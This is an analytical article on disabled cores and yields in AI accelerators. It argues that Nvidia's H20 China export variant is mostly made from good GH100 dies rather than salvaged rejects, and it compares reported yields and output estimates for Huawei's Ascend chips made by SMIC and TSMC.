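Nvidia disables more cores on every H100 than the yield formula seems to require. Published specifications show how many cores are disabled on other accelerators, and the deepest cuts are on chips that Nvidia and AMD adapted to meet US limits on exports to China. The figures for Nvidia's H20, the best-documented of these chips, suggest that it is not made from salvaged rejects.

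### Cores present and cores enabled

The table counts streaming multiprocessors for Nvidia and compute units, the nearest equivalent, for AMD.

| Accelerator | Compute dies | Cores present | Cores enabled | Share disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1 | 128 | 108 | 16% |
| Nvidia H100 SXM5 | 1 | 144 | 132 | 8% |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 1 | 144 | 114 | 21% |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 144 | 132 | 8% |
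| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 160 | 148 | 8% |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 160 | no separate figure | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 224 | no separate figure | – |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 320 | 304 | 5% |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 288 | 256 | 11% |

The H100 counts come from NVIDIA (2022). Fan and colleagues, one of whom works at Nvidia, list the counts for the A100, H200 and B200. For the B300 and Rubin, Nvidia's launch material gives one count for the whole design, which gives no information about spares.

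AMD says that 2 of the 40 compute units on each MI300X compute die are disabled "for yield management". The die measures only about 115 mm², so at 0.1 defects per cm², about 89% of dies would have no defects. Both disabled units therefore probably work on most MI300X dies.

The MI355X has four of the 36 units on each die disabled. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* attributes the larger number to yield. ServeTheHome adds that the extra units let AMD pick the best ones on each die. AMD also doubled the work each unit does per clock cycle in FP8, a low-precision number format, as Tom's Hardware reported from a conference talk in February 2026. A larger unit is more likely to contain a defect, but four spares are still a lot for such a small die, so AMD is probably disabling some units partly because they are slower.

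Nvidia's deeper cuts seem to follow the layout of the die. GA100, the A100's die, has eight groups of 16 cores, and the A100 uses seven groups. Losing a whole group leaves 112 cores, four more than the A100 needs. On GH100, losing a group of 18 leaves 126 cores, 12 more than the H100 PCIe needs. Nvidia lists the PCIe card as having "7 or 8" groups and the SXM5 version as having eight. A die with a fault in the circuits that serve a whole group can therefore be harvested, in the strict sense, as a PCIe card, but it can't become an SXM5 module.

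Some dies have many more working cores than their product uses. Tom's Hardware reported A100 prototypes on China's second-hand market with 124 of 128 cores enabled, 15% more than the standard A100. It was unclear whether Nvidia had made them as an experiment or someone had modified them later. Either way, those dies had working cores in all eight groups, and a standard A100 would have had at least 16 of those cores switched off.

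### Where the disabled cores sit

Measurements show that Nvidia does not disable the same 12 cores on every H100. If it did, the chip's specification would describe a smaller design and have little to do with defects.

Software cannot read a core's physical position directly, but it can launch groups of tasks that must run close together and record which cores run them. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, did this on four H100s in different parts of the world. The 132 cores appeared as 12 groups, although the die has only eight: two groups of nine pairs, five of eight pairs, one of four pairs, and four single pairs.

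The Nvidia patent *Virtualizing Hardware Processing Resources in a Processor* explains the mismatch. Programmers need every unit of a product to look the same, but each die has faults in different places. Nvidia therefore presents an arrangement that every die in the product can supply, with each leftover good pair shown as its own group. One arrangement in the patent covers 63 different layouts of working cores.

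A die can supply the H100's arrangement only if at least seven of its eight groups have eight or more good pairs, so no more than one group can lose more than one pair. All 28 H200s that Fan and colleagues mapped meet this condition, though their disabled cores are in four different patterns.

The B200's spares are shared between its two dies, so the 148 active cores in the table need not be split evenly. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, timed how quickly each core reached different parts of the cache and found 78 active cores on one die and 70 on the other. Fan and colleagues used a B200 with the same split. Chips and Cheese, however, list 74 per die. Nvidia can therefore pair a die that has ten bad cores with one that has two, instead of rejecting the worse die. AMD's compute dies don't have this flexibility, since each one in an MI300X has 38 active units.

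### Three ways to meet the export limits

| Variant | Full version | Main change | US licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | A100 | Links between chips cut from 600 to 400 GB/s | Needed from October 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | H100 | Links between chips cut from 900 to 400 GB/s (SXM version) | Needed from October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | H100 and H200 | 78 cores instead of 132, each much slower at AI arithmetic | Needed from April 2025 |
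| AMD MI308X | MI300X | 80 compute units instead of 304 | Needed from April 2025 |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | B300 | Reportedly one compute die instead of two | Not granted in 2025 |

The first US export limits, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without changing the cores. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) tested the PCIe version of the H800 and found 114 cores, the same number as in the H100 PCIe. A die with faulty link circuits could have become an H800, but those circuits take up a small part of the die, so such dies could not have supplied many H800s.

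In October 2023 the US dropped the test based on links and limited computing power instead, which blocked the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, as Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* describes. Nvidia never published the H20's core count. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* took its count of 78 from an entry in the results database of Geekbench, a benchmark program.

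Losing cores explains only part of the H20's lower performance. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind that matters most for AI, is 148 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), compared with about 1,000 for the H100. The H20's 78 cores would reach about 591 TFLOPS if each ran as fast as an H100 core, so they run this arithmetic at almost exactly a quarter of the H100's rate per core.

That rate puts the H20 just under the limit in the 2023 rules. A chip's score under those rules is its TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so the H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368. The limit was 2,400 for a data-centre chip with a die as large as GH100. Enabling one more pair of cores at the same speed would have raised the score to about 2,429. Nvidia could have enabled more cores by slowing each one further, but at a quarter of the normal rate, 78 is the largest even number of cores that stays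 under the limit.

The rules also explain why Nvidia used such a large die for such a slow chip. At the H20's level of performance, a chip needed a licence if its score divided by its die area in square millimetres was 3.2 or higher. The H20 uses the 814 mm² GH100 die, so its ratio is 2.9. With the same score, a chip with a die smaller than 740 mm² would have needed a licence.

In AMD's software libraries, the MI308X has 80 compute units. If these are spread over eight compute dies, each die has ten active units. If the package has only four dies, each has 20. Either way, AMD has disabled at least half of the 40 units on each die, compared with two per die in the MI300X.

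Reuters' sources described the B30A as a single-die chip with about half the computing power of the B300, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025). Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s B30A ‘Blackwell’ Chip For China Rumored to Feature Dual-Die Design* relayed an analysis by the brokerage GF Securities that gave it two dies. The single-die account fits the reported performance better, but both describe an unreleased product.

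In August 2025 Huang said Nvidia was offering China a successor to the H20, but that the decision was up to the US government and it was "too soon to know" (Fortune, 2025). According to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the government was still considering it two months later. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, but not Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. An H200 sold under that decision needs no special variant, so it looks the same in a production estimate as any other H200.

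### Whether the H20 is a salvaged chip

Selling H20s would cost Nvidia almost nothing if every one used a die too damaged for a better chip. One way to test whether this is true of H20s is to compare the number of cores disabled on each with the number that defects are likely to break.

Nvidia disables 66 of the GH100 die's cores to make an H20, but at 0.1 defects per cm², the cores on a die would average only about half a defect in total. Even at the 0.15 per cm² that Kuruppu and colleagues use in an example, the whole die would average only about 1.2 defects. For defects to disable 66 cores on a typical die, the density would have to be about 9 per cm², roughly 90 times the level TSMC reported for N5 in 2020. At that density, fewer than one die in a trillion would have no defects in the roughly 40% of its area outside the cores.

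Some dies could be much worse than average, so a fairer test is to estimate the share of dies that are good enough for the H20 but have too many faulty cores for an H100 SXM5 or H200. Such a die must have more than six faulty pairs of cores. If defects are independent and their density is 0.1 per cm², about one die in a million has that many. Clustering raises the share, but with α = 2 it is still at most about one in 14,000. If the density is doubled to 0.2 per cm² and clustering is strong (α = 1), the share rises to 0.7%, though many of those dies would also have a defect that no product can tolerate.

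Nvidia sold far too many H20s for them to have come from harvested dies of this grade. It reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, which is about 380,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000. If 0.7% of dies were of this grade, Nvidia would have needed about 54 million GH100 dies, or about 810,000 wafers. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's entire 3 nm and 5 nm output for all customers, including Apple and AMD, in the first quarter of 2025.

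The rest of the H20's specification also suggests that it is not made from rejected dies. It has 60 MB of shared cache, according to Wccftech, so like the H200 it needs all the cache on the die to work, while an H100 can have a defective slice of cache. The H20 also keeps the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s.

Nvidia deliberately cut the H20's speed in double-precision arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. An H100 runs double precision at half the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At that ratio, the H20's 44 TFLOPS in 32-bit would imply about 22 TFLOPS in double precision, but Wccftech lists 1 TFLOPS. Scattered defects would not slow one kind of arithmetic by 95% on every unit of a product while leaving another kind unaffected.

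The same specification lists 44 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with 78 cores because they would have to run at about 2.2 GHz to reach it. The H100's maximum is 1.98 GHz, and at that speed the H20 would need about 87 cores. If the true count were 87, the H20 would still have 57 disabled cores, and the conclusion would be the same.

Most H20s were almost certainly made from dies that could have become H100s or H200s. Nvidia disabled 33 pairs of cores on each H20, and on average only about half a pair of those was faulty.

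### What would count against this

The calculation covers random defects in cores. Nvidia could have had other reasons to keep a die out of its better products, and it could have used those dies in H20s.

A die can have enough good cores and still not qualify for a product because of where the bad ones are. The patent's example rule allows three bad pairs in one group and one in each of the others, and the patent says that dies that break such a rule may be used in another product or discarded. Under the rule implied by the H100's arrangement, a die with only four bad pairs would fail if two were in one group and two in another. But at 0.1 defects per cm², this happens to only about one die in 11,000 if defects are independent, and to about one in 2,000 with α = 2.

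Faults in the circuits that serve a whole group of cores could make more dies available for the H20. If those circuits take up 5% of the die (an invented figure) and there are 0.1 defects per cm², about 4% of dies would lose a group. Such a die still has up to 126 working cores, so it could instead become an H100 PCIe, which does far more AI arithmetic than an H20. Nvidia would have had to choose between the two products for these dies.

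Speed and power failures are harder to dismiss as a source of H20 dies because nobody outside Nvidia and TSMC knows how many dies fail for those reasons. The H20's power limit is 400 W, against 700 W for the H100 SXM5, and its main AI arithmetic runs at a quarter of the usual rate, so a die that leaks too much current for an H100 could suit it well. Nvidia could also have saved up such dies for the first batches, since Hopper production started in 2022 and SemiAnalysis reported in late 2023 that the H20 was about to enter mass production.

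The H20's core count gives some support to the idea that it uses harvested dies. Nvidia could have met the export limit by slowing all 132 cores to about 15% of their normal rate. Cutting the count to 78 instead let it use dies with more faults, since five intact groups of cores would supply that number with 12 to spare. The cut may also have made the chip cheaper to power, or protected H100 sales by making the H20 worse at other work.

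Salvage would be the main source of H20s only if rejects were common compared with H20s. Suppose that out of 100 sellable Hopper dies, ten were fit only for the H20, and Nvidia sold 33 H20s. Then 23 of the 33, or 70%, would still have used dies that could have gone into a better product. Overturning the conclusion would require test data showing that a large share of GH100 dies failed on speed, power or shared circuits. The physical layouts of a few hundred H20s would also help. If many lacked one or more whole groups of cores while others had their active cores spread evenly, those missing whole groups would likely be salvage.

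The case is weaker for the MI308X. Random defects would almost never break half the units on a die as small as AMD's. But AMD has published less about the chip and could have built some MI308Xs from compute dies that were too slow for the MI300X.

The B30A could have used a small number of salvaged dies. A Blackwell die whose link to its partner is broken is useless in a B300 but might work alone. If the link circuits occupied 2% of an 800 mm² die (again an invented figure), a defect density of 0.1 per cm² would put a defect there in about 1.6% of dies. A B30A sold in large numbers would therefore need good dies as well.

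### How variants change the count

Chips made for China use dies from the same wafers as the standard product, so they don't increase the number of gross dies. If most variants use good dies, they also add almost nothing to the die yield.

If Nvidia has 1,000 sellable GH100 dies and makes 300 into H20s and the rest into H100s, the total is 1,000 accelerators before packaging losses. An analyst who estimates 1,000 from wafers and then adds 300 H20s, on the theory that they are salvage, will overcount by 30%. Converting all 1,000 into computing power at the H100's rate also gives too high an estimate, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. By that measure, the 1,000 chips have the computing power of about 744 H100s.

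Buyers pay for memory as well as peak arithmetic. The H20 has 96 GB of memory running at 4.0 TB/s, faster than the 3 TB/s of the original H100. SemiAnalysis calculated that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models, which often spend more time fetching data than computing. Counting each H20 as 15% of an H100, based on peak arithmetic, would therefore greatly underestimate how many users a stock of chips can serve. The H20 also uses as much packaging capacity as an H100, and more memory than the 80 GB version.

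The A800 and H800 need no adjustment for computing power per die, though slow links between chips reduce what thousands of them can do together. A single-die B30A would change the number of accelerators but not their total computing power. Nvidia could use 1,000 good Blackwell dies to make 500 B300s or 1,000 B30As with half the computing power each. If the B30A had two dies, as GF Securities expected, the same 1,000 dies would make only 500 B30As.

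A manufacturer can choose which product a die will become until it sets the fuses. *Virtualizing Hardware Processing Resources in a Processor* describes a process of testing a die, comparing the result with the configuration for a product, and then disabling whatever that product does not need. A stock of 10,000 good GH100 dies whose fuses have not been set could become 10,000 H100s or 10,000 H20s, so its total computing power could equal that of anywhere from about 1,500 to 10,000 H100s. Wafer counts can't narrow this range, because the choice depends on export rules and orders.

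### The H20 write-down

Nvidia's H20 charge in 2025 gives some indication of how freely it could move material from one product to another. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and for orders it had placed with suppliers. The charge it reported in May was $4.5 billion, which Kress said was lower than expected because Nvidia had been able to reuse certain materials.

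She did not say which materials. They may have included unfused dies, or memory stacks, substrates and circuit boards, which don't depend on how many cores the chip has. The $1 billion difference is therefore not a reliable way to count the dies that became H100s or H200s, but it is consistent with the idea that material can be switched to a different product until a certain stage of manufacture.

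The remaining $4.5 billion suggests that Nvidia could not easily turn finished H20s back into better chips. Huang said the company was writing off inventory it could neither sell nor repurpose. If a software update could have restored the missing cores, Nvidia would have had a strong reason to use it, although demand was by then moving from Hopper to Blackwell. The write-down is consistent with Nvidia having fused off the cores.

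Dividing the $4.5 billion charge by the price of an H20 does not give a reliable count of the stranded chips. At $12,000 each, the result is 375,000. Companies carry inventory at cost, not at its selling price, which would make the actual number higher. The charge also included payments due to suppliers for parts that had not yet become chips, which would make it lower.

Written-down chips still exist and can be sold later. In the following quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. AMD took about $800 million of charges on the MI308X and later reversed about $360 million of them when it sold some of that stock. An estimate of chips produced should therefore include written-down chips, but an estimate of chips in use should include them only after they are sold.

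Demand for the H20 did not return when the US agreed in the summer of 2025 to grant export licences for it. Chinese authorities discouraged its use and asked major firms to stop buying it, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia works on new AI chip for China*. Within one year, US and Chinese policy had each invalidated the assumption that Nvidia would keep sending a fixed share of its GH100 dies to China.

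### How many dies fall into each grade

A specification gives the minimum standard for a die, and most dies may far exceed it. The H100 SXM5 would have 132 cores whether 20% or 70% of GH100 dies were perfect. The patent describes setting the standard as a business decision. A looser standard lets Nvidia sell more dies but lowers the performance of every chip in the product, because they must all perform like the worst one.

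Sales of each product don't show how many dies were of each grade either. An H100 PCIe may contain a die with a dead group, a die that used too much power for the SXM5 version, or a good die used to fill an order for PCIe cards. Nvidia can always sell a good die as a lesser product, so sales of the lesser product set only an upper limit on the number of poor dies. If a fifth of Hopper sales were PCIe cards, the share of dies that needed that grade could be anything from zero to a fifth.

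Mapping the cores on shipped chips provides a little more evidence than the specifications alone, as it did for clustering with the unbalanced H200s, but it can't show whether a disabled core was broken, slow or good. The maps also leave out every die that Nvidia threw away.

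## What reports and analysts say about yields of Huawei's Ascend dies

Huawei does not publish yields for its Ascend accelerators. The available figures range from 20% to 50% and come from bank analysts and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. These figures are for dies made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet scanners, so it prints the finest layers with older machines, exposing each layer several times, which tends to lower the yield.

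Most of the yield figures are for the Ascend 910B, which has one compute die of about 665 mm², and the 910C, which has two of them. SMIC makes this die on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process.

### The published figures

In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for the 910C and about 50% for the 910B (Potkin, in *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*). The 20% figure came from a single source. Potkin defined yield as the proportion of chips that come off the manufacturing line "fully functional". Many later articles repeat these numbers without adding evidence. For example, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) took the 20% figure from the Commercial Times, which had taken it from Reuters.

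The Financial Times reported a higher figure in February 2025. In the passage Wccftech quotes, two people familiar with the matter put the yield of Huawei's "latest AI chips" at close to 40%, up from 20% about a year earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the improvement made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, say the 40% figure is for the 910C.

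Later that year, two banks estimated yields of about 30%. Mizuho's estimate is for the 910C, and TechNode took it from Wccftech. Morgan Stanley's is for the 910B and comes from part of a report shared on social media, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Morgan Stanley expected the yield to reach 70% by 2027. Neither article includes the bank's method, so both estimates could be adjustments of the earlier press reports.

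| Date | Origin | Product | Yield | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Reuters, one source | 910C | about 20% | Share of chips "fully functional" |
| November 2024 | Reuters, several sources | 910B | about 50% | Share of chips "fully functional" |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, two sources | "Latest AI chips" | close to 40% | Share of functional chips from the line |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | 910C | about 30% | None |
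| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 910B | 30% | Usable chips per wafer |

The Financial Times and Reuters accounts are hard to reconcile, probably because their figures are for different things or one of them used an old number. If the yield was 20% in early 2024, as the Financial Times reported, and still 20% in November, as Reuters reported, then nearly all of the improvement came in the next three months.

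### How one die can have two yields

Reuters' two figures are also puzzling. The 910C contains the same die as the 910B, so their die yields from the same production line in the same month should be about equal.

Harvesting could explain the gap. At 0.24 defects per cm², the Poisson formula gives a 665 mm² die a perfect-die yield of 20%. If cores take up 60% of the die, the share assumed earlier for GH100, and Huawei can disable the faulty ones, about 53% of dies would be good enough to sell. So the 20% could be the perfect-die yield and the 50% the die yield, although that would mean Huawei accepted partly faulty dies in the 910B and not in the 910C.

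A Korean report that four in five 910Bs were defective has the same ambiguity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* ran the Korean phrase through several automatic translators. Some translations meant that the processors were unusable. Others meant only that they had defects, in which case Huawei could sell many of them with some cores disabled or at lower speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says that most 910B and 910C parts ship with some computing elements disabled. If so, "fully functional" cannot mean that every core on a die works, at least in the 50% figure.

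The difference could also lie in packaging. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to its March 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A die yield of 50% followed by a packaging yield of 75% leaves 38% of the silicon in working accelerators, which is very close to the Financial Times' figure. Reuters' 20% is harder to get this way, because it requires either a die yield of about 27% or dies that weren't tested before packaging. If half the dies work and Huawei pairs them at random, a quarter of the pairs have two good dies, and losing a quarter of those in packaging leaves 19%. Huawei would have little reason to skip testing when half its dies are bad, but a source could have calculated the yield that way.

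A simpler possible explanation is that the 910C was new. Huawei had only sent out samples in November 2024, and a yield from a few early batches can be well below the average for established production.

Tom's Hardware doubted that the 910B's yield was really 20%, arguing that production at that level would make no financial sense. Morgan Stanley's cost estimate weakens this argument. It put the cost of a 910B to Huawei at RMB 50,000, and a 20% yield on a wafer of 78 dies gives an average of 15.6 working dies, so one wafer would supply chips worth about RMB 780,000, or $110,000. A 7 nm wafer should cost far less than that, even with the premium of up to 50% that Potkin says SMIC charges on advanced processes. Press reports also don't establish the lowest yield at which production is viable. Potkin wrote that advanced chips need a yield above 70% to be commercially viable, but three months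 later the Financial Times reported that Huawei was making money at 40%.

Cambricon, another Chinese designer, also has low yields at SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20% for its accelerators and notes that the rejects include chips that missed their speed or voltage targets as well as those with defects. Some of the rejects could still be used in lower-end products.

### The defect densities behind the yields

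The next table converts each yield into a defect density for a 665 mm² die. The first two density columns treat the yield as a perfect-die yield. The last treats it as a yield that includes harvested dies, and again assumes that faults in 60% of the die are tolerable.

| Yield | Poisson | Negative binomial, α = 2 | Poisson, with harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 per cm² | 0.37 per cm² | 0.61 per cm² |
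| 30% | 0.18 per cm² | 0.25 per cm² | 0.45 per cm² |
| 40% | 0.14 per cm² | 0.17 per cm² | 0.34 per cm² |
| 50% | 0.10 per cm² | 0.12 per cm² | 0.26 per cm² |

Whether the yield includes harvested dies matters more here than the choice of formula. If a 50% yield excludes them, SMIC's defect density would be about the same as the 0.09 defects per cm² that TSMC reported for its N7 process in 2019. That is hard to believe, since *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls SMIC's yields poor, partly because its 7 nm processes are immature. If the 50% includes harvested dies, SMIC's defect density would be 0.26 per cm², nearly three times TSMC's.

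A density of about 0.25 defects per cm² fits several of the figures. It gives the 910B die a perfect-die yield of 19% and, with harvesting, a die yield of 51%. It is also close to the 0.26 defects per cm² implied by an Epoch AI illustration, which assumes a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor. But the 70% yield and the 60% share of cores are both assumptions, so the agreement shows only that the reports can be consistent with one another.

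If a reported yield refers to finished packages, dividing it by the fraction that survive packaging gives the die yield. For example, a 40% yield of finished packages, with 75% surviving packaging, means a die yield of 53%. If the whole die must work, with no harvesting, that implies a defect density of 0.09 per cm², compared with 0.14 if 40% were the die yield.

### Morgan Stanley's arithmetic

Morgan Stanley's estimate is the most useful of the five because the bank also gave wafers and dies per wafer. It expected SMIC to make about 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Huawei, with 78 of the 910B's dies on each:

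7,000 wafers × 12 months × 78 dies × 30% ≈ 2.0 million good dies

A yield of 20% gives 1.3 million working dies, and a yield of 50% gives 3.3 million. The maximum, at a yield of 100%, is 6.6 million, or slightly more if SMIC fits more dies on each wafer than the usual formula assumes.

These dies could become 2.0 million 910Bs or 1.0 million 910Cs, before packaging losses. The bank's table also lists the number of 910Cs per wafer as 39, half of 78. Multiplying 39 by 30% gives 11.7 pairs, which is correct if Huawei tests the dies before pairing them. With a packaging yield of 75%, a wafer supplies about nine working 910Cs.

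The revenue forecast provides a check, once you correct its units. Zafar and a Chinese-language summary by 莊 both give SMIC's expected revenue from AI chips as RMB 58.5 million in 2025 and RMB 136 million in 2027, but the amounts must be in billions. At RMB 50,000 each, RMB 58.5 million would pay for only 1,170 chips, and *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* (2025) later gave the 2027 forecast as 136 billion yuan. The shared mistake suggests that the two summaries are not independent.

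With the units corrected, the 2025 revenue would pay for 1.17 million 910Bs, well short of the 2.0 million good dies. The mismatch is larger for 2027, when the forecast revenue would pay for about 1.2 million 910Cs at their 2025 price of RMB 110,000, but 18,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield would supply about 5.9 million. The wafer and yield figures may describe the end of each year, when both are highest. Zafar gives 30% as the yield for the end of 2025 in one place and for the whole year in another. Packaging losses and a memory shortage could account for some of the remaining gap. Whatever the cause, 2.0 million is probably too high an estimate of finished 910Bs.

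### Competing estimates of output in 2025

Other estimates of SMIC's output for Huawei in 2025 differ far more than this. US officials said Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. According to 3DTested, JP Morgan estimated 600,000 to 650,000 dies of 700 mm² or the equivalent. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to produce enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which comes to about 2.5 million dies. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

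The table converts them all to good dies of the 910B's size. The last column shows how many wafers SMIC would need each month at a yield of 30%.

| Estimate | What it counts | Good dies | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | Up to 200,000 finished chips | up to 530,000 | up to 1,900 |
| JP Morgan | 600,000–650,000 dies of 700 mm² | 630,000–680,000 | 2,200–2,400 |
| Morgan Stanley | 7,000 wafers a month | 2.0 million | 7,000 |
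| Patel and colleagues | Dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs | 2.5 million | 8,900 |

The conversion brings the two lowest estimates close together. If all 200,000 of the officials' chips were 910Cs and a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 530,000 good dies. By the same conversion, JP Morgan's dies would make roughly 240,000 working 910Cs. The production plan that Tsai and Li relay from the Financial Times, for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, would need a similar number of dies, 500,000 before packaging losses. The estimate of 2.5 million dies is more than twelve times the officials' 200,000 chips, but about five times the number of dies needed to make them.

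The highest estimate is the least firm. Patel and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that with enough memory Huawei would have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 from all its dies, including those it got from TSMC. That is fewer than the 1.5 million they expect from SMIC's dies alone. Packaging losses of a little over a fifth would explain the difference, but only if Huawei used none of TSMC's dies. They also suggest that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies every month, which is impossible because that many wafers have room for at most 1.7 million. 3DTested's version of the claim, several million chips a year, is more plausible.

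3DTested reports that SemiAnalysis expected up to 1.2 million dies in the fourth quarter of 2025, nearly half the year's total. Many of those would not have become accelerators until 2026. An estimate of finished chips for 2025 could therefore be much lower than 2.5 million dies would suggest, even if it rested on the same assumptions about SMIC.

### Yield against wafers

Yield alone could explain the difference between Morgan Stanley's and SemiAnalysis's estimates. At 7,000 wafers a month, a yield of 38% instead of 30% would give 2.5 million good dies, and 38% is within the range given in the press reports.

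The reported yields can't explain JP Morgan's estimate. SMIC would get only 650,000 good dies from 7,000 wafers a month if its yield were about 10%, half the lowest reported figure. At a 20% yield, it would need about 3,500 wafers a month to make that many. So JP Morgan must have assumed no more than about half as many wafers as Morgan Stanley, unless it knew of yields much worse than those in the press.

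SemiAnalysis' estimate is almost four times JP Morgan's. Yield could account for at most a factor of 2.5, if SemiAnalysis assumed 50% and JP Morgan 20%, and the number of wafers would account for the remaining 1.5. Analysts writing in the same year probably did not choose opposite ends of the range. If they assumed 50% and 30%, yield would account for a factor of 1.7 and the number of wafers for 2.3.

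The number of wafers depends on SMIC's capacity and on how much of it goes to Ascend. Morgan Stanley put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 22,000 wafers a month in 2025, rising to 42,000 in 2026. Patel and colleagues gave 45,000 by the end of 2025, which they called conservative, then 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The investment bank Jefferies, cited in China Daily (2025), put SMIC's production at nearly 50,000 a month, presumably counting only its advanced processes. Part of the difference may again be that some figures are averages for the year and others are for December.

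The share of SMIC's capacity that goes to Ascend dies is even less certain. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 wafers for Ascend is about a third of its 22,000-wafer estimate of capacity. At a yield of 30%, JP Morgan's estimate of Ascend dies would require only about a tenth of that capacity, and SemiAnalysis' estimate would require a fifth of a capacity of 45,000 wafers. SMIC and its customers can change these shares quickly. Fortune (2024) noted that Huawei reportedly used one facility for both phone processors and AI chips. Patel and colleagues explain that phone processors have had priority because small dies make better business sense. By the usual formula, a wafer has room for about 440 Kirin 9020 phone processors, of which about 300 would work at Epoch AI's assumed yield of 70%. The same wafer would supply 23 working Ascend dies at a yield of 30%.

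The published capacities differ by a factor of 2.3, the yields by a factor of 2.5, and the implied allocations by a factor of about three. The number of wafers is therefore more uncertain than the yield. Knowing how many wafers SMIC ran for Huawei could rule out more of these estimates than a better yield figure could.

### Dies made by TSMC

For some of Huawei's accelerators, SMIC's yield does not matter because TSMC made the dies. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that US rules forbid Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made in foreign fabs. Huawei still obtained a large stock of dies through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the shipments. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. The think tank IFP puts it above 3 million, but that figure covers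 dies for all Chinese AI firms.

The first three terms of the production identity do not apply to a stock of good dies. Two million dies make one million pairs, and a packaging yield of 75% leaves 750,000 working 910Cs, the total in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At the same packaging yield, 2.9 million dies give about 1.1 million 910Cs. Applying a die yield of 30% to either stock would be a serious mistake, because the defective dies have already been excluded.

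All of this assumes that the counts are of good dies. Foundries usually sell whole wafers, and Epoch AI describes the purchase as roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers, which Huawei obtained through Sophgo. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would be 50,000 wafers with about 3.9 million gross dies. Two million good dies would then mean a yield of 51%, and 2.9 million would mean 74%. Both yields are reasonable for TSMC. At the 0.09 defects per cm² it reported for N7, 55% of 665 mm² dies would have no defects, and harvesting could raise the yield to 79%. The counts may differ because CSIS and SemiAnalysis treated partly faulty dies differently. If either count is of gross dies, however, it has to be multiplied by the yield to get the number of good dies.

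Tom's Hardware applies the 75% packaging yield to Huawei's AI chips in general, but CSIS' sources were talking about the 910C, which has two compute dies and eight stacks of memory. If the loss comes from joining these ten parts, each bond succeeds about 97% of the time. A 910B, which has one die and four stacks, would then survive packaging about 87% of the time. Huawei's packaging has probably improved since March 2025. Epoch AI assumes an 80% yield in its model, which would raise the number of 910Cs made from 2 million dies to 800,000.

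If 75% of assembled 910Cs work, each working one uses about 2.7 good dies and nearly 11 stacks of memory. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both say that memory limits Huawei's output more tightly than dies do. Chinese-made memory is an alternative, but only 20 to 30% of the newest high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's main memory maker, works, according to the Reuters report in Popa (2026), *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

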